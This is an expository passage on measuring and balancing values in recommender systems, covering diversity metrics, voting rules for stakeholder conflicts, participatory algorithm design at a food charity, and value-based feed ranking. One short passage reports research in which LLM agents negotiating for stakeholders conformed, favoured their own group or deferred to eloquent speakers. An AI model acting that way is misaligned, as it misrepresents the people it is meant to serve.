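If the site were perfectly proportional, it would still score 0.17 against the equal target. Archivists who argued about whether the site had "solved" representation would be arguing about what they owe to small archives. Jacobs and Wallach think many debates about definitions of fairness are similarly about values. They want people to argue about those values openly, because the people a system affects can't easily join in when the disagreement is hidden in the mathematics.

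The proportional target also takes the holdings as given. If A is large because nineteenth-century scholars cared more about the region it covers, a recommender with a perfect score will reproduce their priorities.

The distance also doesn't measure the quality of the recommendations. A may get more of them because its documents are more relevant to what people are researching, or only because its descriptions are fuller and the algorithm finds them more easily. The distance is 0.30 in both cases, although only the second looks like a fault. The site could also reach 0 by recommending irrelevant charters from C. The distance doesn't show who benefits, either. If A and C swapped shares, making the recommendations 20%, 30% and 50%, it would still be 0.30.

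Finally, the formula counts the last place on a list as much as the first.

### Diversity measures from theories of democracy

In *Recommenders with a mission*, Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), a group of computer scientists and media scholars in the Netherlands, address the problems of targets and position for news. They start with the purpose of diversity rather than a formula, using the legal scholar Natali Helberger's account of four models of democracy. Citizens need different things from the media under each model.

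In the liberal model, people know best what they need, and a recommender should follow their interests even if those are mostly cat videos and celebrity news. In the participatory model, citizens should take an active part in society, so everyone should hear about the same important topics, in a form they can understand. The deliberative model centres on debate, so the tone should be calm and competing opinions should get equal space. Supporters of the critical model reply that calm debate favours those who already have power. They want more emotion and more marginalised voices.

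The researchers use these models to derive five measures, one of which has two forms. Each measure compares recommendations with something else, and "high" means a large difference, which may be good or bad. The table follows the later version of the measures, from *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022).

| Measure | What it compares | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
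|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (topic) | Topics recommended and topics the user has read | Low | High | – | – |
| Calibration (complexity) | Difficulty of recommended articles and of those the user has read | Low | Low | – | – |
| Fragmentation | News stories recommended to different users | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation | Emotional intensity of recommended and available articles | – | Medium | Low | High |
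| Representation | Political viewpoints in recommended and available articles | – | In proportion | Equal | Inverse |
| Alternative voices | Presence of minorities in recommended and available articles | – | Medium | – | High |

This is effectively a values hierarchy, though the researchers don't call it one. As in other values hierarchies, nobody can deduce the lower levels from the higher ones. In 2020 the researchers thought the critical model called for low fragmentation, because everyone should notice society's imbalances of power, but that entry is blank in the 2022 table. They don't consider any of the models better than the others, and they leave the choice to each media organisation.

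The original five measures had different scales, and four of them ignored position. RADio replaces them with one formula. It first gives each article a weight of 1 divided by its rank, so that the first counts fully, the second half and the tenth a tenth. The weighted share of a category x, such as a topic, is then:

Q*(x) = (sum of the weights of articles in x) ÷ (sum of all the weights)

The second step compares Q* with the reference distribution P, which may be the available articles, the user's reading history or another user's recommendations. RADio uses the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If M is the average of P and Q*, then:

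distance = √[ ½ Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/M(x)) + ½ Σ Q*(x) log₂(Q*(x)/M(x)) ]

The sums run over all categories. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

The weights can change the result a great deal. Suppose the archive site shows ten charters, five from A, three from B and two from C, in that order. The shares match the holdings, so the total variation distance is 0. But with RADio's weights, A gets 78% of the attention, B 15% and C 7%, almost the same as the 80%, 15% and 5% that looked unbalanced before, and the RADio distance is 0.25. This assumes that attention falls as fast as 1/rank, which a team should check against its own users. On a page where people scan everything, the weights would exaggerate the imbalance.

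### What the test on news data found

Vrijenhoek and colleagues tried the formula on data from Microsoft's MSN News, covering a million users over six weeks in 2019. They compared four neural recommenders, which had learned to predict clicks, with a ranking by popularity and a random selection. Software estimated each article's reading difficulty and emotional intensity, grouped articles about the same event, and looked up the people and parties they mentioned. These are the average scores for the top ten recommendations:

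| Measure | Four neural recommenders | Most popular | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (topic) | 0.57–0.58 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Calibration (complexity) | 0.35–0.36 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Fragmentation | 0.88–0.90 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Activation | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Representation | 0.12–0.14 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Alternative voices | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The clearest result is that the neural recommenders stay closer to the topics people have read about before, as expected of models that predict clicks. This suits the liberal model. They also fragment the audience slightly less than random selection does, but a score near 0.9 means that two users' lists still have very little in common. A broadcaster that wanted a shared public agenda would be unlikely to find any of the six satisfactory.

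Other results raise doubts about the measures. Randomly selected articles differ most from the available pool in viewpoints and minority voices, although Vrijenhoek and colleagues say that random selection should reflect the pool. Chance variation in short lists may explain some of this difference, but the neural recommenders' lists are equally short. Taken literally, the scores would also make random selection the best choice for a critical newsroom, a conclusion the researchers reject.

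One reason is that the distance has no direction. If minorities make up 10% of the people in the available articles, a list that leaves them out scores about 0.23, and so does a list that raises their share to 31%. The 2020 version avoided this by measuring minority voices with a ratio that distinguished more from less, and by changing the target for viewpoints to suit the model, so that a low score was always good. Putting everything on one scale made the measures easier to compare but lost the direction.

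Content validity is weakest for alternative voices. The software counts a person as a minority voice if it can't match the name to a Wikipedia page. It would count a local shopkeeper from the majority population but not a famous politician from an ethnic minority. The researchers call this largely oversimplified. They also had no correct answers to check the software's labels against.

The longer journal version, *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2024), examines how much the results depend on small decisions. With broad categories such as "news" and "sports", the average topic calibration is around 0.6. With narrower ones such as "baseball", the same recommendations score around 0.8. Neither is wrong, but a manager who saw only one could draw a very different conclusion about how well the recommendations match readers' interests. The formula also treats two left-wing parties as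 no more alike than the far left and the far right, and it can't detect a skewed reference. If a newsroom rarely quotes women, a recommender that reproduces this gets a perfect score. The researchers suggest comparing with an outside reference, such as other organisations' coverage or the parties' shares of seats.

Vrijenhoek and colleagues also compare RADio with intra-list distance, the usual measure of diversity, which averages how different the articles on a list are from each other. The four neural recommenders all scored between 0.98 and 0.99 on intra-list distance, since almost any two news articles use different words. To use RADio, a newsroom must at least state which feature it cares about, what to compare the recommendations with, and whether the difference should be large or small. Vrijenhoek and colleagues want editors, managers and engineers to answer these questions together.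 They warn that otherwise an organisation could use the scores for "ethics-washing", or outsiders could learn to exploit them.

The archive researchers asked people what they valued but haven't yet produced formulas, while RADio has formulas for values taken from political theory. Neither has shown that its measures match the judgement of the people they are meant to serve. The 2020 paper lists Jacobs and Wallach's tests as future work.

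Other researchers have nevertheless adopted RADio, helped by *RADio-* (2024), which simplified the original code because it was slow and hard to reuse. *D-RDW* (2025) judges its news recommender partly by how close its RADio scores come to target values that the researchers chose themselves. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) switches off the weighting by position. It also keeps the name "alternative voices" for a measure that compares the framing of recommended articles with the framing of articles the user has already read. A high score means readers get unfamiliar perspectives, whether or not anyone from a minority is speaking.

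## Settling conflicts between values and between groups

The archive researchers' measure of balance between groups has no weights yet. Any team that measures several values has to decide how to combine the results. A design that scores well for listeners may score badly for musicians, and the service can run only one default ranking.

### Three designs, three winners

Suppose three groups score three designs for a recommender out of 10.

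| Design | Users | Providers | Public | Sum | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 6 | 18 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 7 | 17 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 2 |

A has the highest sum. The Borda count, a voting rule, uses only the order in which each group ranks the designs. With three designs, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place none. B wins because the public ranks it first and the other two groups rank it second. If the team requires a score of at least 5 from every group, only C qualifies, although it has the lowest sum and the fewest Borda points.

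All three calculations are correct, but they give different answers because the first selects for the greatest total benefit, the second for broad support and the third for protection of whoever does worst. A team that picks one of these rules is choosing between values, even if it thinks of the rule as a technical detail.

| Method | Result here | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A, with equal weights | Whoever sets the weights |
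| Minimum for each group | C, with a minimum of 5 | The worst-served group, and whoever sets the minimum |
| Pareto comparison | No winner | Anyone who benefits from the current design |
| Borda vote | B | Whoever decides which groups vote and on what |
| Deliberation | Depends on the discussion | People with time and confidence, and whoever runs the meeting |
| Each user's choice | Probably A for most users | Users who change settings, and whoever sets the default |

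**Weighted sums** are easy to compute, and feed-ranking formulas use them too. In the example, design A wins if a provider's point counts for less than 1.5 times anyone else's, B wins between 1.5 and 3, and C wins above 3. Whoever sets this weight can therefore make any of the three designs win.

Adding up scores also relies on a point meaning the same to everyone, but users may simply give high scores more readily. If the team rescales the scores so that each group's least favourite design gets 0 and its favourite gets 1, B wins with 1.87, against 1.5 for A and 1 for C, even though nobody's opinion of any design has changed.

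The result of setting **a minimum** is equally sensitive to the number chosen. At 4, both B and C qualify, and B has the higher total. At 6, nothing qualifies. Burke and colleagues describe a simulated shop that recommends the most profitable of the items a customer is predicted to like. If it considers only items with a predicted rating above 4.9 out of 5, it has few profitable ones to choose from. If it lowers the minimum to 3.0, customers reject too many recommendations. Profit is highest with a minimum of 4.5. A minimum chosen this way gives customers some protection, but only as much as is most profitable for the shop.

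**Pareto comparison** rules out a design if another is at least as good for every group and better for one. A design that scored 9, 2 and 6 would be ruled out, because A is better for users and no worse for the other groups. But none of A, B and C rules out another. Burke and colleagues mention measuring how far each system falls short of the best available combinations, but this requires a definition of distance, which brings back the problem of weights. A company that allows only changes that harm nobody gives a veto to groups that are already doing well. If its service ran A, it could never switch to B or C, because users would be worse off under either.

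Still, a conflict may be milder than people expect, so it is worth checking. Stanford GSB's *Using Data Science to Get Food and Volunteers Where They’re Needed Most* (2026) reports two field experiments at VolunteerMatch, a site that connects volunteers with organisations. A new ranking spread sign-ups more evenly, and 8% more opportunities received at least one response. Total matches did not fall significantly, and the site made the ranking its default.

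**Voting** avoids comparing the size of people's scores, but the result can depend on the list of options. Suppose the engineers add two slightly worse copies of A, which every group ranks just below A itself. The Borda count now gives A 9 points and B 8, so A wins even though no group has changed its view of A or B. Users could also vote tactically. On the original list, they could turn B's win into a three-way tie by ranking B last. If they voted honestly but their ballot counted three times, A would win with 7 points to B's 6.

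Deliberation can produce a better option. Providers might explain that they gave option A a score of 2 because it hides new work, and the engineers might be able to fix that. But deliberation favours people who argue well or can attend every meeting, so Burke and colleagues point designers to research on unequal power in public decision-making.

Letting each user choose between conflicting values suits matters of taste. It works less well for fairness to musicians, because a musician's audience depends on all users' settings combined, which musicians don't control. Few people change their settings, so the company's default would decide most of the outcome anyway.

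### Values without a common scale

Adding up scores assumes that enough of one value can make up for a loss of another, which is hard to accept for some losses. If a job site hid well-paid vacancies from women, more clicks from everyone else wouldn't make it right. A Borda vote doesn't solve the problem, because an option ranked second gets one point less than the option ranked first, whether the difference between them is a duller playlist or a serious breach of privacy.

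A supporter of weighted sums could reply that organisations already trade values against each other. A company that pays for one privacy engineer when it could afford ten has put a price on privacy, and an explicit weight at least lets others criticise that price. This is a good argument for being open about trade-offs, but it doesn't show that a large enough gain elsewhere can make up for every loss.

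A team can treat some values as limits and trade off the others within them. Burke and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, which a system must satisfy, from soft constraints, which only affect how it ranks against alternatives. A ban on discrimination could be a hard constraint, while variety and convenience are weighed against each other. Groups can still disagree about which values should be hard constraints, and a group whose main concern is only weighted while another's is guaranteed will want an explanation.

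### A food charity lets its stakeholders vote

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) started from individual judgements and built a working prototype with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers collect surplus food from donors and deliver it to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. The charity's dispatchers choose who receives each donation, and staff were unsure how to balance short trips against need. The prototype recommends recipients to the dispatcher.

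According to *Social Choice and AI* (Procaccia, 2026), a lecture by one of the researchers, the 23 participants were three employees, six donors, six volunteers and eight people from recipient organisations. Each began by answering 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary organisations should get a donation. The organisations differed in such things as travel time, size, local poverty and income, access to fresh food, and how long ago they had last received a donation. The researchers limited what could influence the votes before anyone voted by leaving out addresses and types of organisation, in case these led people to guess the recipients' race, gender or age.

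From the answers, the researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each factor:

score = (weight₁ × travel time) + (weight₂ × poverty rate) + …

chance of choosing the first organisation = Φ(first score − second score)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 84%. This simple model predicted better than the more complicated ones the researchers tried.

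In a second session, participants wrote their own rules by assigning points to each factor. Thirteen then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their learned models. Each person then saw graphs of both models, without being told which was which, and went through the cases where the two gave different results. Of the 15 who finished, ten chose the learned model and five their own rules. On 50 new comparisons from each of 14 people, the learned models matched their choices 83% of the time on average, and the written rules 78%. But many people had updated the learned model last, so it had the advantage of reflecting their latest thinking.

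The two methods also brought out different values. One manager's rules favoured poor areas, while her comparisons gave more weight to travel time because they made her think about daily operations. She chose the model learned from her comparisons because she found it more realistic. A man from a recipient organisation instead kept his rules, although they predicted only 76% of his answers and the learned model predicted 90%. He thought policy should come from principles and didn't trust his case-by-case answers.

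### Whose votes counted

The next decision was how to combine the models. All but one participant thought a group's influence should depend on its role. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Members of each group shared its votes equally. For each donation, every model ranks all the eligible organisations, and a weighted Borda count combines the rankings. The dispatcher sees the top twelve, with an explanation and each group's average ranking, and makes the final decision.

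In this vote, each of the three employees had about 15 votes out of 100, while each of the eight people from recipient organisations had three. One could object that these weights copied the existing hierarchy, but participants from outside the charity supported them because staff knew the whole operation. Donors mostly gave their own group the least influence, since they play no part once the food leaves their premises.

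That defence doesn't cover the people who eat the food, because none of them took part. Recipient organisations often have no reliable way to contact them, and Lee and colleagues planned to include these people later. The other groups cared about need, but they couldn't agree to a share of zero on those people's behalf.

Seeing the other groups' models changed some opinions. One manager learned that volunteers cared less about travel time than she had assumed, and suspected that she had mostly been hearing from those who complained. A volunteer found that staff gave little weight to poverty, income and food access. This made her trust the charity less, though she thought the shared algorithm was fair.

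### The effect on past donations

Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers'.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of donations (Gini index, where 0 is equal and 100 is one organisation getting everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Share going to the less-served half of organisations | About 5% | About 20% |
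| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in the recipient's area | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Trips became shorter, although staff had worried that spreading donations more widely would lengthen them. Choosing recipients at random would have lowered the Gini index further, to 32, but would not have favoured poorer areas. The dispatchers had distributed donations unevenly partly because they tended to remember organisations they had used recently, not as a deliberate policy, so there was room to improve both equity and distance.

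The comparison probably makes the algorithm look somewhat better than it is. The simulation excluded organisations that were closed or couldn't take the type of food, but real dispatchers also have to find someone who answers the phone and wants the delivery. A small pantry with one part-time volunteer is therefore harder to match with a donation on a busy afternoon than in the simulation. It is also unclear how much the unequal votes mattered. Rerunning the simulation on the same donations with equal votes for each group would be an easy way to find out.

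### What the charity's software uses now

In 2019 the researchers planned to deploy the system. A related tool did reach dispatchers, but it works differently. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* describes this tool, Suggested Nonprofits, which is part of the software that 412 Food Rescue and similar charities use. The nonprofit behind the software credits research with Min Kyung Lee, who led WeBuildAI, and her colleague Jonathan Lynn. The tool removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, then ranks the rest by distance and time since their last donation. The description mentions no votes and no models of individual people. The only results that Procaccia's 2026 lecture presents for the voting system are still those on historical data.

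The tool leaves out local food insecurity because the data don't cover every area where the charities operate. Its two ranking factors, distance and time since the last donation, closely match the two that the charity's staff weighted most heavily in 2019. The volunteer who wanted more attention to poverty and food access could reasonably be disappointed, although the cause may be the gaps in the data rather than anyone's power.

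Food Rescue Hero reports that the tool became widely available in 2024. Ridge, one of its directors, writes in *People Over Algorithms* that rescues have since doubled at the quarter of sites that had received the fewest. That is encouraging, but the article gives no comparison group. Some sites at the bottom of any such list are there because of a few quiet months and would have recovered anyway.

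Other algorithms in the same service can also affect who gets food, because even a fairly chosen recipient won't receive a donation that nobody collects. *Contextual Budget Bandit for Food Rescue Volunteer Engagement* (2025), from a project with 412 Food Rescue, describes earlier research showing that software for notifying volunteers can cause severe differences between areas.

An algorithm may be easier to deploy when fewer people decide how it works. *Automating Food Drop* (2024) presents a platform that matches truck drivers carrying rejected or surplus food with food banks. Its researchers chose the matching rule themselves, using theory and experiments, and the platform went live in April 2024. Lee's group is still pursuing the participatory approach. UT Austin's *Current Projects* page describes work with an international food rescue organisation to extend the framework to more people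 while keeping it in line with local needs.

### Software that votes on people's behalf

WeBuildAI's models can vote on thousands of donations without a meeting, an arrangement Procaccia calls virtual democracy. But a model can misrepresent the person it represents. The learned models' agreement with people's own answers ranged from 94% down to 56%, which is little better than chance. However, according to a theorem that Procaccia states informally, prediction errors are unlikely to reverse the order of two options if their true Borda counts are far enough apart.

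The theorem treats errors as random noise around each voter's real ranking, so it would not help if all the recipients' models were wrong in the same direction, for example because the list of factors omitted something important to recipients.

Recent projects use language models to settle such conflicts. *Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) proposes a travel recommender in which separate agents represent the traveller, providers such as hotels, and third parties such as residents worried about overcrowding. Each agent draws up a ranked list of suggestions, and a voting rule combines the lists. Researchers have already used voting among software agents, each representing a fairness concern, in a lending algorithm for Kiva.

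The choice of voting rule also affects the outcome. Suppose three agents rank three destinations X, Y, Z and two rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each alternative by three votes to two, so it wins under any Condorcet method, a rule that picks the option a majority prefers to every other. Under Borda, which gives two points for each first place and one for each second, Y wins by 7 points to 6 because two agents rank X last and nobody ranks Y last. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026), which applies the idea to job matching, notes that Condorcet methods favour majority winners while Borda also tends to help niche objectives.

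Agents can have unequal votes too. *Lark* (2025) weights each stakeholder agent's Borda vote by its influence, and describes this as robust to strategic manipulation. That claim is too strong, because the users in the earlier example could force a tie by ranking B last. Lee and colleagues argue only that, in their own system, one person's model would be hard to rig for a particular result because it affects many unpredictable decisions. Forster and colleagues would hide each agent's preferences from the others, which should also make tactical voting harder.

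Instead of voting, the agents could negotiate in ordinary language. In a comparison by Uchoa and colleagues, which Forster and colleagues review, mediation by a language model sometimes favoured marginalised groups, while a voting rule tended to raise overall benefit. The comparison tested only one voting rule, so it can't establish a general difference between mediation and voting. Forster and colleagues also cite research in which negotiating agents conformed to each other, favoured their own group, or gave too much weight to whoever spoke first or most articulately. A voting rule would stop an eloquent agent from persuading the others, but it can't correct an agent that misunderstands what hotel owners want.

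Lee and colleagues' participants in WeBuildAI supplied the judgements behind their models, inspected the resulting graphs and could reject a model that didn't represent them. With these agents, by contrast, a hotel owner may never see the prompt that tells a language model to represent hotels. Forster and colleagues suggest basing agents on surveys, interviews or co-design and testing the results with real stakeholders, but their framework is still a proposal. Until someone checks an agent against the people it represents, its vote is better evidence of what the designers think those people want than of what they do want.

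Someone also has to choose the rule for aggregating preferences. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) gives language models decisions where two established rules lead to different recommendations. It varies who has the authority to choose between the rules and examines whether the model still commits to a recommendation. A model's ability to carry out a Borda count doesn't give it the authority to decide that Borda is the right method.

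### Providers who want different things

Members of one group can also disagree with each other. Most methods for treating providers fairly aim to give similar providers similar exposure. Tu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Equity vs. Equality*, argue that this overlooks what providers need. A new brand may mainly want people to see it, while an established one wants sales. Their algorithm, EquityRank, uses a separate estimate of what each provider gains:

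gain per view = value of a view + (chance of a sale × value of a sale)

Each provider has a target, and the ranking is fair if total gain divided by target is the same for every provider. EquityRank first scores each item by its relevance to the user, then raises the items of providers who are behind their targets and lowers those of providers who are ahead. A setting controls how strong this correction is, so the platform still decides how to weigh users' interests against providers'.

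The researchers tested EquityRank in simulations using data on Amazon musical instruments and video games, businesses in Alaska, and beer reviews. They compared it with other methods, including a simple rule that picks the provider furthest behind its target and shows that provider's most relevant item. The best version of EquityRank was slightly fairer than the rule on three of the four datasets, and less fair on the beer data. It was much better at giving each provider the mix of gains from sales and views that the provider wanted. The correlation between the mix received and the mix wanted was 0.51 to 0.85, against at most 0.32 for the other methods. It also generally kept recommendations more relevant at similar levels of fairness.

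However, the researchers had no access to real data on providers' needs, so they drew the values and targets at random, averaging 10 for a view, 100 for a sale and 50 for the target. The results show that the algorithm can satisfy varied needs once they are expressed as numbers. Finding out those needs would take interviews like those Kaya and Bogers conducted, and turning the answers into numbers would be even harder.

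Awkwardly, the formula can also give fewer views to sellers who value them more. Suppose two sellers have equal targets, and each makes a sale on one view in ten and values a sale at 100. The first values a view itself at 10, so it gains 20 per view. The second values a view at 30, so it gains 40. To give them equal total gains, the system must show the first seller twice as often. Both sellers therefore have a reason to understate what a view is worth to them.

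Providers have an even better reason to ask for a high target. Tu and colleagues say that the platform and its providers should ideally negotiate the targets. They suggest that targets could keep disadvantaged providers' income from falling too low, or let merchants who pay higher promotional fees expect greater returns. In the second case, the formula would count a ranking as fair even though some sellers had paid for their advantage.

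## Building the measures into the ranking algorithm

A measure affects what people see only once engineers connect it to some part of the system. Suppose a news app can estimate the political viewpoint of every article, and its editors want readers to see a wider range of views. Its engineers could use those estimates in any of six parts of the system.

| Place | What the news app could do | Main weakness |
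|---|---|---|
| Eligible items | License articles from more publishers, or exclude those that fail a standard | An article is either in or out |
| Training labels | Train the model on judgements of balance as well as on clicks | The model learns the labellers' mistakes too |
| Scoring formula | Add a bonus for certain viewpoints | A strong prediction of clicks can outweigh the bonus |
| Re-ranking | Reorder the articles that scored best | Earlier steps may have removed the most useful ones |
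| Constraints on the whole list | Require at least two viewpoints in every ten articles | The rule may bring in a poor article |
| Interface | Link to other viewpoints under each story, or offer a control | Readers may ignore it |

### Filters, bonuses and rules for whole lists

Excluding an item is different from giving it a low score, because in a combined score a strength can make up for a weakness. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) builds feeds from interviews with users. When it used a single prompt, the language model gave high ratings to posts on subjects the user had ruled out, because those posts met the user's other wishes. The project now uses one prompt to filter out unsuitable posts as a hard constraint, and another to rate the rest, where trade-offs are still allowed.

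Somebody has to set the weights in a scoring formula. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026) uses one adjustable number to control how much a post's credibility counts relative to its original score. The researchers tried values from almost zero to 64 on simulated feeds to map the available compromises, but a platform would still have to pick one. Weights can also come from data. Stray and colleagues describe a Twitter study in which researchers treated the rarely used "see less often" control as a reliable sign of negative value and used it to work out how much value likes and shares imply.

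A bonus in the formula can also fail to achieve its purpose, because the formula scores each item separately. Suppose a list has room for three articles. For one reader, the left-leaning articles score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the right-leaning ones 0.6 and 0.5, so all three places go to left-leaning articles. A bonus of 0.15 for right-leaning articles raises the best of them to 0.75, enough for third place. But a reader with the opposite tastes already gets three right-leaning articles, and the bonus only increases their lead. A rule requiring every list to include both sides gives both readers a mixed list.

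Such a rule can cover more than one screen. Stray and colleagues suggest that a recommender could plan for diversity over days or weeks using reinforcement learning, a method that learns from the results of whole sequences of choices. They also describe penalising the recommender for what it shows the users who receive the largest share of unhealthy content. This would help with items such as diet videos, which may be harmless one at a time but harmful in large numbers.

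The effect of an interface control depends on the ranking formula behind it. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, Twitter's 2023 formula gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, so people could improve their feeds by spending a little time marking tweets they didn't want. If that weight had been near zero, marking tweets would have done almost nothing.

Companies can also remove some of the places where engineers could add such measures. According to X's documentation for an earlier 2026 release, quoted in heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, the company had removed all manually created features and most heuristics. Instead, a model based on Grok, X's language model, estimated relevance from each person's history. To make such a system favour credible sources, engineers would have few hand-written rules to edit and would probably have to change the training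 data, the weights or a later step.

### Seven steps to a more diverse news feed

Stray and colleagues give a composite example of how a large company might choose between these options and implement one in a news recommender. The designers want people to understand several political perspectives and become more tolerant. The example doesn't describe a real product, so it has no results.

1. Research unintended consequences. The plan assumes that readers currently see too little diversity and that seeing more would make them more tolerant, and the evidence on both points is mixed. The team studies earlier attempts to build tolerance through exposure, including failures, and tests the idea on its own users. Some people may react to opposing views by rejecting them more firmly.
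2. Develop a metric. The team settles on "productive" diversity, meaning disagreement that is ultimately constructive. Human raters judge whether sets of articles include constructive contributions from several perspectives, and a model learns to predict their answers.
3. Consider different designs. The app could show related articles from other viewpoints below each story, or it could change the ranking. In the example, the team changes the ranking.
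4. Implement the change. Engineers add the model's predictions to the ranking, which is difficult because diversity belongs to a set of articles. From 500 candidates, one can choose ten in about 250 billion billion ways, so the system can't score every possible list and needs a shortcut.
5. Evaluate the change and argue for it. The team tests the new ranking on stored data, then on small groups of users. If diversity rises but engagement or another measure falls, the team has to negotiate with colleagues over whether the gain is worth the loss.
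6. Establish guardrails. The company limits how far later changes, including those by other teams, may reduce diversity.
7. Monitor outputs and outcomes. The team watches for bugs and changes in the audience, and keeps asking users or raters whether the lists are productively diverse. It also studies whether people have become more tolerant, and whether that is still the right goal.

The sixth step matters because teams keep adjusting a ranking after launch. An engineer who is improving click predictions might undo the diversity gain without noticing. But a limit on each change may be too weak. If the diversity score starts at 0.60 and every change may lower it by up to 1%, ten changes can lower it to 0.54 without breaking the rule. A fixed minimum of, say, 0.58 would prevent this.

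Guardrails protect only the metric, so Goodhart's law still applies. If publishers learned to add a token quotation from the other side, predicted diversity could stay high while the articles became no more constructive. The raters and surveys in the seventh step are meant to catch this.

### Ranking posts by the values they express

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues put a much broader set of values into a ranking. They re-rank posts that X has already chosen for a person's "For You" feed. The language model GPT-4o rates how strongly each post, including its images and links, expresses each of the 19 values in Schwartz's theory. The prompt defines the values and includes two posts that the researchers scored by hand.

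The ratings run from 0 to 6, and a 0 can mean either that the post has nothing to do with the value or that it opposes it. A joke mocking tradition and a photo of a cat would both get 0 for tradition, so someone who wants to avoid attacks on tradition can't do it by changing that value's weight.

Users give each value a weight between −1 and 1, according to whether they want to see more or less of it. The score is the dot product of the weights and ratings. An engagement formula is also a weighted sum, but it uses predicted responses instead of ratings.

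The system shows the highest-scoring posts first and keeps X's order for ties. Suppose a user sets Caring to 1, Achievement to 0.5 and Reputation to −1, and leaves the other values at 0.

| Invented post | Caring | Achievement | Reputation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours cook for a sick friend | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| A nurse is proud of winning an award | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 + 3 − 2 = 3 |
| A founder boasts about a record year | 0 | 6 | 5 | 0 + 3 − 5 = −2 |

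If the user moves Reputation back to 0, the scores become 4, 5 and 3, and the nurse ranks first. Small changes to a slider can therefore reorder a feed, but the user can at least work out why.

### Whose reading of a post?

This formula needs reasonably accurate ratings. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues checked their model's ratings on 4,562 posts, each rated by at least four people. The posts came from a dataset that Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) describe in *Whose Values?*. The model's rating differed from the people's average by 0.95 points, compared with 1.07 points between an individual's rating and the average of the others. The model did at least as well as individuals on 16 of the 19 values.

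Individuals are a low standard for comparison here, though, because they disagree so much. Everyone who annotated a post reading "Not all disabilities are visible!" agreed that it strongly expresses equality and doesn't express tradition, but they were divided on humility. For 8 of the 19 values, how much people cared about the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post.

Epstein and colleagues also compared how different raters ordered the 19 values within a post. On average, two people's orders had a correlation of only 0.20. GPT-4o, without examples or further training, did worse, correlating at 0.17 with individuals. These correlations make the disagreement look larger than it is, because most values are absent from most posts. If two people each faintly see a different value and no others, they agree on 17 of the 19 ratings, but their correlation is about −0.05. Even so, a model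 can come close to the average opinion and often disagree with the person whose feed it is ranking.

Further training GPT-4o on 600 posts on which people largely agreed raised its correlation with individuals to 0.29. When the researchers also used each person's answers to 25 calibration questions, the correlation reached 0.33. A platform could ask new users such questions, but the extra effort would put some of them off.

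Recognising what a particular community appreciates seems to be harder still. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell highly upvoted comments from the rest, using 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities. They measured the chance that a model would rank a highly upvoted comment above one of the others, which is 0.5 for guessing. The best prompted model reached 0.62, and a much smaller model trained separately on each community averaged 0.74. With a basic prompt, the language models missed over 80% of the comments that communities appreciated, such as inside references, casual humour and personal experience. Telling GPT-4o to consider Schwartz's values worked no better by this measure than showing it three examples.

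Upvotes are an imperfect sign of what a community values, and models newer than those Goyal and colleagues tested may do better. But the result suggests that a platform with many communities should collect examples from each one before it relies on a general prompt.

### Do people recognise their own values?

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues then tested whether users could tell the difference. In Study 1, 141 Americans filled in a questionnaire about their values and compared four pairs of unlabelled feeds, each containing 20 posts. In each pair, one feed kept X's order, and the other ranked the same pool of roughly 270 posts by one of the participant's most important values. Participants had to say which feed contained more of that value.

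They were right 76.1% of the time, against 50% for guessing. If they guessed whenever they didn't recognise the feed, they recognised it about half the time. Results for individual values ranged from 47.1% for interpersonal conformity (avoiding upsetting others) to 100% for dominance, though only four people saw a feed ranked by dominance. The result was 89.7% for caring and 62% for independent action. One possible reason for the lower figure is that X's feed already favours novelty and independence, so ranking by them changes less.

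In Study 2, 250 people set the weights themselves. Everyone saw 19 sliders, but depending on their group they could move one, up to two, three, four or five, or all of them. They adjusted a feed until it suited them. Then, in four comparisons using new posts, they tried to pick out the feed with the same settings. People who had moved one slider were right 72.6% of the time. Those who had moved more were right 61.5% of the time, so they recognised fewer than a quarter of the feeds if we assume they had a 50% chance of guessing the others correctly. Moving more than two sliders made no significant further difference.

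Part of the problem was the comparison with X's feed. When the researchers used a random order instead, people who could move all the sliders were right 69.4% of the time, up from 61%. But a user who sets several weights also has to judge a mixture of values. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) adapts this way of labelling values to the answers of language models. It multiplies each value's relevance by the user's priority for that value, and avoids some of the complexity of a mixture by using only the two values with the highest results to guide the answer.

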